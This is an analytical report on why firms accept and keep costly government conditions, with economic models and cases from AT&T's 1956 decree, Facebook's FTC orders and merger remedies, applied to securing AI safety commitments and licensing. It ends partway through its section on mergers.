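# Why firms accept costly conditions from governments, and whether this could secure AI safety commitments

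## Why a firm accepts a costly condition, and when it keeps its word

Governments control many things that firms need, such as merger approvals, export licences, public contracts and the right to sell in a market. They often grant these only if the firm takes on a burden in return. The firm may have to sell a division, protect its customers' data, hire from certain groups or let an inspector in. Many firms agree even when the burden is expensive. Economists and lawyers have studied why firms agree, when they break their word, and how much a government may demand. The same questions now arise for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because governments also control some of what they need.

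A small American case shows how such a bargain works. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and internet companies, told internet providers in a speech to let customers use the applications of their choice. The agency then investigated Madison River Communications, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet phone calls. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) reports that the company signed a settlement and paid $15,000 without admitting anything, and the FCC dropped the investigation. The blocking stopped. Because internet calls compete with a telephone company's main product, Madison River probably gave up some income from calls, but it avoided a long dispute with its regulator.

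### Basic terms

A *condition* is a burden that a firm takes on in return for *access*, a permission or benefit that a government controls. The firm's *outside option* is what it would earn if it refused the condition and went without access. Access takes several forms, and a government can take back some much more easily than others.

| Access | What the firm wants | How the government can withdraw it |
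|---|---|---|
| Merger | To buy or combine with another company | With great difficulty once the companies have combined |
| Licence | To do something the law otherwise forbids, such as exporting certain goods | Revoke the licence or refuse the next one |
| Market | To sell a product in a country or region | Restrict the product or order it off the market |
| Contract | To sell to the government itself | End the contract or give the next one to a rival |
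| Chips | To buy the hardware that AI needs | Block further deliveries; chips already delivered go on working |
| Room to grow | To expand past a limit that a regulator has set | Keep the limit in place until the firm has met the condition |

A firm may also accept a condition to end a lawsuit or an investigation, as Madison River did. The usual means is a *consent decree*, a settlement between a government and a firm that a court enters as an enforceable order. Agencies also issue their own consent orders, which work similarly. Madison River's was one of these, though the FCC called it a decree.

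A *structural remedy* is a one-time change in ownership, such as selling a factory to a competitor. A *behavioural remedy* governs the firm's conduct for years, so someone has to keep monitoring it. Under *self-attestation*, the firm declares that it meets the condition, with no outside check. An *assessor* is an outside person or firm that checks compliance, regardless of who appoints and pays it.

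In AI, *compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers often run one before release.

### The acceptance test

Write V for the value of access, C for the cost of the condition and U for the outside option. The firm agrees if

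V − C ≥ U

Economists call this the participation constraint. Rearranged, it becomes C ≤ V − U, so the most a government can demand is the difference between what the access is worth and what the firm could earn without it. Even a large market gives a government little power over a firm that can sell nearly as profitably elsewhere. The cost C includes delay, disclosed secrets and customers lost to competitors, as well as money spent on compliance.

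A hypothetical firm that values access at $10bn and its outside option at $3bn will accept any condition that costs it up to $7bn. It would readily accept one that costs $0.5bn.

### Agreeing under the threat of a rule

Sometimes the firm already has its access, and the government offers only to hold off on making a rule. European, Japanese and Korean carmakers made such agreements with the European Commission to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) cites them as an example and observes that the threat of legislation usually drives European and Japanese agreements. The firm's outside option then depends on how likely the rule is and how much it would cost the firm.

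Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, works this out for a food producer that can adopt safety measures now or wait to see whether the government imposes them. The producer volunteers if and only if

Bᵥ + S − Cᵥ − qL ≥ r(Bₘ − Cₘ − qL) + (1 − r)(B₀ − pL)

The left side is the expected payoff from volunteering: the benefit Bᵥ from sales and goodwill, plus any subsidy S, minus the cost Cᵥ of the measures, minus the loss L from a contamination episode times its probability q. The right side is the payoff from waiting. With probability r the government imposes a mandatory standard, which has its own benefit Bₘ and cost Cₘ. Otherwise nothing changes, and contamination has the higher probability p. If there is no subsidy and no liability, and the benefits are the same in every case, all of this reduces to

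Cᵥ ≤ r × Cₘ

To avoid a rule, a firm will accept a voluntary cost of up to the rule's cost multiplied by its probability of passing. If a rule would cost the firm $4bn and has a one in four chance of passing, the firm will spend up to $1bn to avoid it.

Under the full inequality, a producer facing no threat and no subsidy acts only if extra sales and lower expected damages cover the cost. When the rule is certain (r = 1), the expected damages cancel out, and the firm should always volunteer, because voluntary measures earn at least as much goodwill as compulsory ones and leave the firm free to choose the cheapest method. This result depends on Segerson's explicit assumption that the voluntary measures protect consumers exactly as well as the rule would, but a firm that can bargain over the level of protection will try to negotiate a lower one.

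*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models this bargaining for pollution. In their model, when there is a single firm, some agreement always suits both sides, and a more likely law generally leads to a larger cut in pollution. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed. The government's threat therefore affects what the firm agrees to as well as whether it agrees.

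Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, take the probability of legislation as given. Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator raise it by working harder to persuade the legislature, and they let the firm move first. The firm can then clean up a little voluntarily, which leaves less for a law to achieve. The regulator therefore puts less effort into getting one, the probability falls, and the firm negotiates from a stronger position. In their model, this early self-regulation leaves society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows, and better off if the regulator can only legislate. But when they fix the probability and let the regulator influence the strictness of the law instead, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. The mechanism is still plausible for AI companies that publish safety policies while lawmakers are debating what to require. Such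 a policy can be useful and also make a binding law less likely.

### The compliance test

Once a firm has its access it faces a separate decision, and it faces it repeatedly: whether to go on meeting the condition. Let s be what the firm saves by breaking its word, d the chance that somebody detects the breach, u the chance that the government then uses its sanction, and L the firm's loss if that happens. The firm keeps its word if

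s ≤ d × u × L

The firm in the earlier example, with $10bn of access and a $3bn outside option, would save $0.5bn by ignoring the condition. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.2, and the chance that the government then withdraws access is only 0.3, since officials often prefer a warning or another round of promises. Withdrawal would cost the firm $7bn, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.3 × $7bn = $0.42bn. That is less than the $0.5bn saved, so the firm signs and then cheats. If the chance of detection doubled, the expected penalty would rise to $0.84bn and the firm would comply.

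| Firm's choice | Expected payoff, detection 0.2 | Expected payoff, detection 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the condition | $3bn | $3bn |
| Sign and comply | $9.5bn | $9.5bn |
| Sign and cheat | $9.58bn | $9.16bn |

At the lower rate of detection, this firm would accept a condition costing up to $7bn but comply only if it cost $0.42bn or less, about 6% as much. A firm that means to cheat will sign almost anything, so a government can't infer much from how readily a firm agrees. A condition costing $8bn would drive away an honest firm, which would be left with $2bn, but a dishonest one would still expect $9.58bn.

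A smaller sanction can also deter more than a larger one if the government imposes it more often. At the lower rate of detection, a $3bn fine that the government imposes nine times out of ten has an expected cost of $0.54bn, which is enough to make this firm keep its word. The $7bn loss of access, which the government imposes only three times out of ten, is not enough.

This analysis assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk and weighs only expected gains and losses. Real firms also care about their reputation, and their employees may refuse to take part in a breach or may report it. Large breaches are easier to spot than small ones, so d probably rises with s. Nobody knows d and u precisely, especially before the first violation, so the test is mainly useful for finding the weak term in an arrangement.

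### What changes the terms

Access that a government cannot take back most directly weakens a firm's reason to comply. After a merger closes, the government can no longer threaten to withhold approval, so L shrinks to the loss from any fine or court order the law still allows. Access granted in instalments, such as a yearly licence or a renewable contract, keeps L large for as long as the firm wants the next instalment. A limit on growth that stays until the firm finishes the required work is stronger still, because a promise alone does not lift it.

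Sunk investment, meaning money a firm has spent and cannot recover, can weaken the firm's bargaining position. A firm that has built offices and data centres for one market would lose them by leaving, so its outside option is worth less. If that option falls from $3bn to $1bn in the example, the government can demand up to $9bn instead of $7bn. Firms can foresee this, and a cautious one will hold back from investing until it trusts the government to keep to the original terms. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017) compares pollution agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and finds that the parties carry them out when regulators can commit credibly to the objectives. Such commitment is harder when power is fragmented and policymaking is open to many participants. Sunk investment in meeting the condition itself gives a firm less reason to break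 its word. Once it has paid to rebuild its security systems, it would save only the running costs by doing so.

The government may also depend on the firm. A ministry with a single supplier will hesitate to cut it off, and the supplier knows this. In the example, if u drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to $0.14bn, and the probability of detection would have to reach 0.72 to restore compliance. Conditions on an indispensable firm probably need a lesser sanction that the government can impose without losing the supplier.

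Accepting a condition costs a firm more if its competitors escape it, because they can undercut the firm. They may also share the benefit without complying. For example, if an industry can avoid a law by cutting its total pollution, each company would prefer that the others make the cuts. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can reduce the chance of any agreement. But in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) find that when an industry must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax, a group of firms still has an incentive to take part while the rest free-ride.

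Other conditions benefit a large firm overall because they burden smaller rivals more. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a business conference at which an executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa explained why it would testify in favour of compulsory climate legislation. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, and it wanted the law to take account of past progress when allocating emissions permits. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) similarly argues that leading AI companies benefit from a voluntary federal scheme for reviewing their models because they gain a part in writing the rules and can keep competitors outside. That incentive is real, but the essay infers the companies' motive largely from how calmly they reacted, which is weak evidence because a company that sincerely wanted oversight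 would have reacted in much the same way.

### Legal limits in the United States

A US court may find a condition unlawful even if the firm consents to it. Under the *unconstitutional conditions doctrine*, a government may not use a benefit to get someone to give up a constitutional right. This holds even if the government had no obligation to offer the benefit, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) explains. An agency therefore cannot defend a condition just by saying that it could have refused the permit.

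Two Supreme Court decisions set the test for when a government can demand property in exchange for a building permit. *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) requires an "essential nexus", a connection between the condition and the harm the permit system is meant to control. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) adds "rough proportionality". In that case, a city demanded part of a shop owner's land in return for permission to expand the shop. According to *PLF and the history of unconstitutional conditions*, by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which had urged this outcome on the Court, the city had to make an individual finding that its demand matched the project's impact in kind and extent, and could not do so. The foundation adds that under both decisions, a benefit to the public is not enough to justify a demand for property.

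These cases concern land, and it is unclear how far courts would apply them to software. Requiring a developer to check a model for dangers its release would create would probably satisfy both tests, but requiring the developer to pay for an unrelated public programme might satisfy neither. Officials occasionally make this distinction themselves. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, reviewed Google's purchases of the advertising companies DoubleClick and AdMob, its consumer-protection staff wanted to use the review to win better privacy practices. The competition staff objected, and the Cato Institute reports that the agency decided against doing so.

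The leading case on speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars for work against HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to organisations with a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck the requirement down because it governed what an organisation professed even in work that used no federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds Under the Leadership Act of 2003* (2013) interprets the law as giving the government wide latitude over the message inside a programme it funds, but no control over speech outside it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Unconstitutional conditions doctrine* describes a related principle for contracts, under which courts uphold a limit on a contractor's speech if the work reasonably requires it. Courts are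 thus more likely to uphold terms that a government sets for an AI system it is buying than terms that govern what the supplier says or sells elsewhere.

An agency also needs authority from a statute. Madison River never challenged the FCC's authority, but Comcast, a much larger company, did. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order against Comcast because the agency lacked jurisdiction over the company's internet service. Madison River had settled five years earlier over a closely related practice. Under the acceptance test, it may have been right to settle, because $15,000 is far less than a lawsuit costs. An agency without legal authority can still obtain agreement from a firm that finds resistance too expensive.

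### Arm-twisting and its defenders

Lars Noah, a law professor, called this kind of pressure "arm-twisting" in the title of a 1997 article. He worried that such wide discretion is difficult to control. *Agency Threats* (Wu 2011) quotes this concern and then argues against it. By threatening a company privately, an agency avoids having to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court, as it must when it makes a rule. Companies that depend on federal contracts are especially exposed, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Regulating in the Shadows*, because an agency can extract a large payment by threatening to exclude them from all federal business, even when they believe they did nothing wrong.

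Wu defends threats only when an industry is changing fast. A formal rule written early fixes the law for years on the basis of poor facts, and litigation adds more years of uncertainty. Doing nothing gives up public oversight while the industry is taking shape. A warning or a negotiated promise is quicker, and the agency can change it as it learns. Segerson's model provides another argument, that a firm free to choose its own method will usually meet a target more cheaply than one that must follow a prescribed process.

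Brito answers that agencies have alternatives to both a premature rule and inaction. They can hold inquiries, investigate and run workshops, and the law provides for emergency rulemaking. The FCC opened an inquiry into Powell's principles three years after his speech, and it could have done so at the start. This is a good reply to the claim that threats are necessary, but it is less persuasive on speed, since an inquiry doesn't change anyone's conduct while it lasts.

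The more practical objection is that informal threats can become outdated if an agency never replaces them with binding rules. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) compares the FCC with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in the late 1980s used informal guidance for medical devices that ran on computers. The FDA left its guidance in place while computing changed radically, and the guidance became stale and counterproductive. The FCC, by contrast, turned its early warnings into binding rules and enforced them. Cortez concludes that agencies should use threats only as a short step towards binding law. That also seems the better reading of Wu's argument, since uncertainty about a new industry is a reason to wait for facts, which eventually become available.

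*Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, by Barth, Brau and colleagues, collects research on European pollution agreements and finds a recurring trade-off in negotiating behind closed doors. Talks between only the regulator and the industry are flexible and quick, but they shut out third parties and make it easier for the industry to capture the regulator, so targets tend to be lower. Public participation and strong monitoring correct this, but they use up much of the time and money saved. Many of the agreements were also not legally binding, which puts u close to zero in the compliance test.

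### Licensing AI models

The most direct way to attach safety conditions to AI would be to require developers to obtain a licence before they train or release a model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that such a requirement could survive a legal challenge in US courts if Congress and the responsible agency design it carefully. They regard licensing as sound policy and are affiliated with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with dangers from advanced AI.

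Much depends on what the First Amendment protects as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that people write to train and run models, but probably not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court treated the program as speech. On appeal, by their reading, the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that people use to exchange ideas from object code, which only instructs a machine. Engineers discuss and revise training algorithms much as researchers discussed Snuffle, but nobody debates trillions of weights one by one. The analogy is reasonable but weakly supported, since *Bernstein* binds no other court and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

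A model's output is harder to classify as speech. Mark and Scher think courts will treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech, but will not give the model itself speech rights. Requiring a licence to release a model could then count as a *prior restraint*, a government restriction that applies before anyone speaks. Courts are hostile to outright bans on publication, but they tolerate some licensing schemes with proper procedural safeguards, and Mark and Scher expect a model licence to qualify. They are much less confident about a related proposal to classify AI research as secret, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

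Legal authority is the larger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, so Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system needs a new statute. Just Security reaches the same conclusion about the federal review scheme of June 2026, because the order that created it disclaims any compulsory licence and cites no statute that could support one. Even with a statute, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for a field that changes within months. Mark and Scher are less worried about due process, but they advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins, because the government must follow fair procedures before taking it away.

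Agencies avoid part of this difficulty when they attach conditions to access that Congress already lets them control. Export controls, for instance, rest on statutes with civil and criminal penalties, so an agency that ties safety terms to an export licence can already refuse the licence. It would still have to show that the statute covers those terms.

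## Consent decrees: AT&T in 1956, Facebook in 2012 and 2019

In 1956 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge. In 2012 Facebook settled privacy charges by agreeing, among other things, to run a proper privacy programme for 20 years. Any firm that applied for an AT&T patent could find out immediately whether AT&T was complying. Facebook's users could not inspect its privacy programme, so they depended on an outside assessor, who repeatedly reported that it worked.

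### What AT&T kept and what it gave up

AT&T controlled 98% of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of the local ones (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90% of the equipment market. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. People called the group the Bell System.

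In January 1949 the government sued AT&T, alleging that it shut competitors out of the equipment market by using exclusive supply contracts and refusing to license patents. The government asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable royalties.

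The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research, and with the department's support, AT&T got the suit frozen in 1952, during the Korean War. When AT&T then lobbied for dismissal, the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, invited it to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in June 1954, and the only major item was licensing its patents for reasonable royalties. Eighteen months later, the Justice Department agreed to settle along those lines.

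The final decree of January 1956 was somewhat tougher than AT&T's offer. AT&T had to license its existing patents royalty-free to almost any applicant, and later patents at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric.

The acceptance test explains why AT&T preferred this. Its outside option was to go to trial. If p is the chance of losing the case and B is what a break-up would have cost the company, then AT&T gained by settling as long as

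C ≤ p × B + the cost of the trial

The cost C was modest. AT&T had been charging royalties of 1% to 6% of a licensee's net sales, and more than half of its patents were mainly useful in industries where it did not compete. Regulators set its telephone rates to give it a certain return on its investment, so losing royalties probably hurt it less than it would have hurt an unregulated firm. The ban on entering other industries closed off future opportunities, which are harder to value. B was much larger, because a break-up would have taken away a manufacturer with a guaranteed customer. If B was ten times C, AT&T should have settled if its chance of losing at trial was above 10%, even if the trial cost nothing.

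Investors seem to have seen it this way. By early 1954, AT&T's shares had gained about 11% relative to the other companies in the Dow Jones index. The shares jumped in March, when AT&T's managers met the attorney general to discuss ending the case, and barely moved when the decree came two years later. A settlement that raises the defendant's share price is probably less harmful to the company than investors had feared. The government couldn't demand much more, because the Defense Department's opposition made a court-ordered break-up less likely and so reduced p.

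### What the free patents did

The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited the opened ones. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even if it is free to use, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention.

The difficulty is knowing how many citations the Bell patents would have received anyway. The study compares each one with patents from other companies that came out in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had the same number of citations before 1949. It uses only Bell patents published before the lawsuit, because AT&T might have changed what it patented once the government sued. There were 4,731 of these, and 4,533 had at least one match, which gave 70,180 patents for comparison. The study then estimates

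citations per year = constant + β₁ × Bell + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Bell × After)

*Bell* is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for a comparison patent. *After* is 1 for the years 1955 to 1960 and 0 for 1949 to 1954. β₁ measures any lasting difference between the two groups, β₂ measures the general fall in citations as patents age, and β₃ is the effect of the decree.

Before 1955, the comparison patents received 0.183 citations a year. Bell patents received 0.004 fewer (β₁), and citations to the comparison patents later fell by 0.064 a year (β₂), so without the decree a Bell patent would have received 0.115 a year afterwards. The decree raised this by an estimated 0.020 (β₃), or about 17%. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to around 940 extra citations in total.

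The method assumes that nothing else happened in 1955 to make Bell's technology more attractive. An especially convincing check is that citations to Bell patents did not increase at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had patent-sharing agreements with AT&T and so gained nothing new from the decree. Former Bell employees did not drive the result. About 70% of the increase came from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, AT&T had preferred to swap licences with firms that had patents of their own, and start-ups rarely had any.

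The estimated value of the extra inventions, $5.7bn in 2017 dollars, is an upper bound because it assumes that none of them would have existed without the free patents. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives $5.8bn, from the study's final version. In that version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again find a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

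The government had sued over telecommunications equipment, but the decree did almost nothing for that market, even though about 42% of the patents related to it. An independent manufacturer could now copy AT&T's telephone designs for free, but AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. AT&T's own telecommunications patenting did not slow down, which is evidence against the explanation that the decree had little effect because telephone technology had run out of new ideas.

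In May 1954, before the 1956 decree, Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called a policy of licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing". He later defended the decree, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit". The government sued AT&T again in 1974 on much the same charges, and that case ended in the break-up of the Bell System in the early 1980s.

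The lawsuit against AT&T may have helped spread the transistor before it was settled in 1956. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger find in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that use of the transistor spread dramatically after AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952, three years into the suit. A later cut in royalties had no additional effect. For small firms, being able to get a licence without negotiating seems to have mattered more than the price.

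Everyone knew which patents AT&T's decree covered, and any company that AT&T turned away had every reason to complain, so d in the compliance test was close to 1 and compliance was not the main problem. The free licences covered only patents published before the date of the decree. From early 1955, AT&T's pending applications took unusually long to reach publication compared with those of other companies, probably because AT&T was delaying them so that it could still charge royalties. Even a simple condition gives firms an incentive to exploit its limits in this way, but here the delays affected few patents, since more than 82% of those covered dated from applications filed before 1949.

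### Facebook's first order

In November 2011 the FTC charged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private, then repeatedly allowed others to see it. For example, when users restricted posts to friends, the apps those friends used could still access them. The law did not allow the FTC to fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so Facebook paid nothing. The company was also preparing to go public, and an open federal case would have been awkward. It therefore had little reason to refuse the settlement.

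The final order, issued in August 2012, was to last 20 years. It prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected users' information and required it to get their express consent before sharing anything beyond what their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years. Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and the FTC approved the choice.

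Around 2014, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but at the time Facebook let apps gather information about users' friends too, so Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper article in December 2015. It asked Kogan and the consultancy to delete the data and accepted their written assurances that they had. It did not tell the affected users until 2018, after further press reports had caused a scandal.

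PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 covered the months when Facebook was dealing with the problem privately. It concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance.

### Why the assessments missed it

PwC's work was what accountants call an attestation. Facebook's managers described the privacy programme and asserted that it was effective, and PwC examined that assertion. PwC inspected documents and tested whether particular controls worked as described, but the managers' description largely determined which controls it tested. A control can work as described and still fail to protect anyone. Kogan collected the friends' data through a channel that Facebook had deliberately opened, then passed it on outside Facebook's systems, where no test of Facebook's internal procedures would find it. An auditor of an AI developer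 could similarly check that the company follows its own safety policy without asking whether the policy prevents harm.

PwC also had a commercial reason to be lenient, because Facebook could hire a different assessor next time. There is no public evidence that this changed PwC's conclusions, and it did report at least one weakness. In 2018 Facebook told Senator Ron Wyden that PwC, in its 2013 assessment, had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how some of its partners that made phones and other devices were using people's data. The FTC received the assessment but took no enforcement action at the time, and the finding was redacted from the published version.

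A better assessor would have raised d, the chance that someone detects a breach. But the 2013 finding suggests that u, the chance that the government then acts, was also low, and better assessment would not have changed that.

### The second order

The FTC reopened its investigation in March 2018 and announced a new settlement in July 2019. A federal court approved it in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*, so many documents call it the 2020 order. It replaced the 2012 order's terms with stricter ones.

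| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | $5bn |
| Who answers for privacy | Employees whom Facebook picks | A board committee of independent directors, plus compliance officers |
| Certification | None by the chief executive | Quarterly and annual, by Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers |
| New products | General duty to address privacy risks | A documented privacy review before every launch or change |
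| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses and pays; the FTC approves | The same, but the FTC can also remove the assessor |
| Basis of the assessment | Management's assertion, with tests of controls | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |

The requirement in the last row addresses the weakness in PwC's work, because the assessor may no longer rely primarily on what managers say. The certifications give top executives a reason to ask questions before they sign. Shareholders pay a corporate fine, but executives who sign a false certificate risk personal civil and criminal penalties.

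The $5bn penalty was nearly 20 times the largest earlier one for a privacy violation. It equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8bn, but only about 3% of the roughly $162bn the company took in from 2013 to 2018, while the first order was in force. If Facebook's managers had foreseen in 2013 a one in five chance of eventually paying $5bn, the expected penalty would have been $1bn, or 0.6% of revenue over the period. Any safeguard that slowed growth enough to lose more revenue than that would have looked too expensive.

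Facebook's shares rose when news of the amount leaked, as AT&T's had when a settlement began to look likely. This is weaker evidence than in AT&T's case, because Facebook had already warned investors to expect a penalty of $3bn to $5bn, and part of the rise was probably relief that the uncertainty was over. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement. They objected that it did not change the business model that rewarded Facebook for collecting data, and that it released the company from a wide range of past claims. The majority replied that a court might well have awarded less after years of litigation. That is a reasonable argument for the amount, but it also shows that the FTC had little it could credibly threaten.

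### The 2023 allegations and the fight over who decides

In May 2023 the FTC said that Facebook, by then called Meta, had broken its promises again. According to The Record, the agency alleged that Meta had misled parents about their control over whom their children could contact on its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented how much private data it gave to app developers. The agency also said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme.

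The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* proposed rewriting the 2020 order rather than imposing another fine. It relied on a statute that lets the agency modify its orders when conditions have changed or the public interest requires it. Meta would have had to stop making money from the data of users under 18 and hold back new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme met the order's requirements.

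The commissioners voted 3–0 to begin the proceeding, but one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted that the restriction on minors' data was related closely enough to the earlier violations. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a law firm's critique, reports his doubt and calls the proposed order extraordinary. Bedoya's concern resembles the nexus requirement that the Supreme Court applies to building permits, though the legal basis is different.

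At an FTC hearing in November 2024, Meta's lawyer said that the company vigorously disputed the allegations, and argued that the agency could not modify the order in this way even if they were true. Meta holds that only the federal court that approved the settlement can change it.

In March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceeding against Meta and found that none of the company's five constitutional claims was likely to succeed (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 the FTC ruled that it had the power to modify consent orders (*Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025). Four months later, the appeals court gave Meta a partial victory. It reversed District Judge Timothy Kelly's ruling that the court had no continuing jurisdiction over Meta's agreement with the FTC, and sent the case back (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy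 Restrictions*).

The dispute was still in court in 2026. Meta had renewed its request to stop the FTC's proceeding, and in April the government opposed it, arguing that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law allowed the agency to modify its orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told the judge that autumn that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. The government has defended the proceeding under both a Democratic and a Republican administration, so politics alone doesn't explain the delay. After three and a half years, neither the FTC nor a court had made a final decision on whether Meta broke the order.

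Such delay lowers the expected penalty in the compliance test even if the government eventually wins. AT&T's decree left less room for dispute because its central obligation applied to a fixed list of patents. An order that governs a changing business for 20 years will need amending, and the parties to Facebook's order never settled who could amend it.

### Did the second order change the company?

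There is a good case that the 2019 order changed how Facebook handles privacy. Meta says it has since spent more than $8bn on privacy and expanded the teams working on it from a few hundred people to more than 3,000. The required review now happens before a product launches, when engineers can still change the design easily. The stronger assessor also appears to have done its job, because it found weaknesses and the FTC used its findings.

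Facebook has also changed how it handles its own mistakes. It kept quiet about Cambridge Analytica for more than two years, but in July 2020 it announced that about 5,000 developers had kept receiving some users' data after it should have cut the developers off. That lapse became part of the FTC's 2023 case. The errors in Messenger Kids mostly predated the second order, so they are weak evidence of whether the order worked.

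None of this shows that users' data is safer. Meta reported the spending itself, and it amounts to roughly 1% of the company's revenue over the same years. Spending measures effort, and a large compliance department can produce many reviews without stopping many products. The assessor's full findings would be better evidence, but only parts of them are public.

A recent verdict is a reason to be careful with Meta's own account. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies concerned the outside investigation of app developers that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Regulators and users had relied on Meta's description of that investigation as a sign that the company was fixing its problems.

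A judge then ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25bn, the largest penalty against the company over the scandal (The Straits Times, *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, 2026). That is five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country. If the order survives any appeal, a company in Meta's position will have to consider the states as well as the FTC when it estimates L.

The states have also begun to ask for different conditions. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17bn to settle claims by nearly every state that it had hidden evidence that its apps were addictive to children. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the terms: Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and stop showing them the "likes" on their posts. Anyone with a test account registered to a teenager can check whether these limits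 work, without Meta's permission and without relying on its managers' description. It is harder to check whether Meta correctly identifies users under 18, and the states will still need access to the company's records to do so.

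## Merger remedies: what happened after the deals closed

AT&T and Facebook accepted conditions to settle accusations about what they had already done. Companies that want to merge negotiate beforehand, while the government can still stop them. The government's bargaining power is strongest just before the deal closes and much weaker afterwards. Live Nation merged with Ticketmaster in 2010 and T-Mobile with Sprint in 2020, both on conditions meant to protect competition. By the end of 2026, a jury had found Live Nation and Ticketmaster to be illegal monopolists, and the company that was supposed to replace Sprint had given up its network.

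### Leverage before and after closing

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and wait while the Justice Department or the FTC reviews it. If the agency expects the merger to harm competition, it can sue to block it. Even a case the companies would probably win takes months, and in the meantime financing becomes more expensive, employees leave and customers put off signing contracts.

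The companies face much the same choice as AT&T did when it weighed a settlement against a trial. Let G be what they expect to gain by merging, p the chance that a court blocks the deal, and D the cost of delay and litigation. They accept a condition that costs C if

C ≤ pG + D

Suppose a merger is worth $4bn to the companies, they have a 30% chance of losing in court, and delay would cost them $0.4bn. They will accept a condition costing up to $1.6bn. Even if they were certain to win, they would accept one costing up to $0.4bn to avoid the delay.

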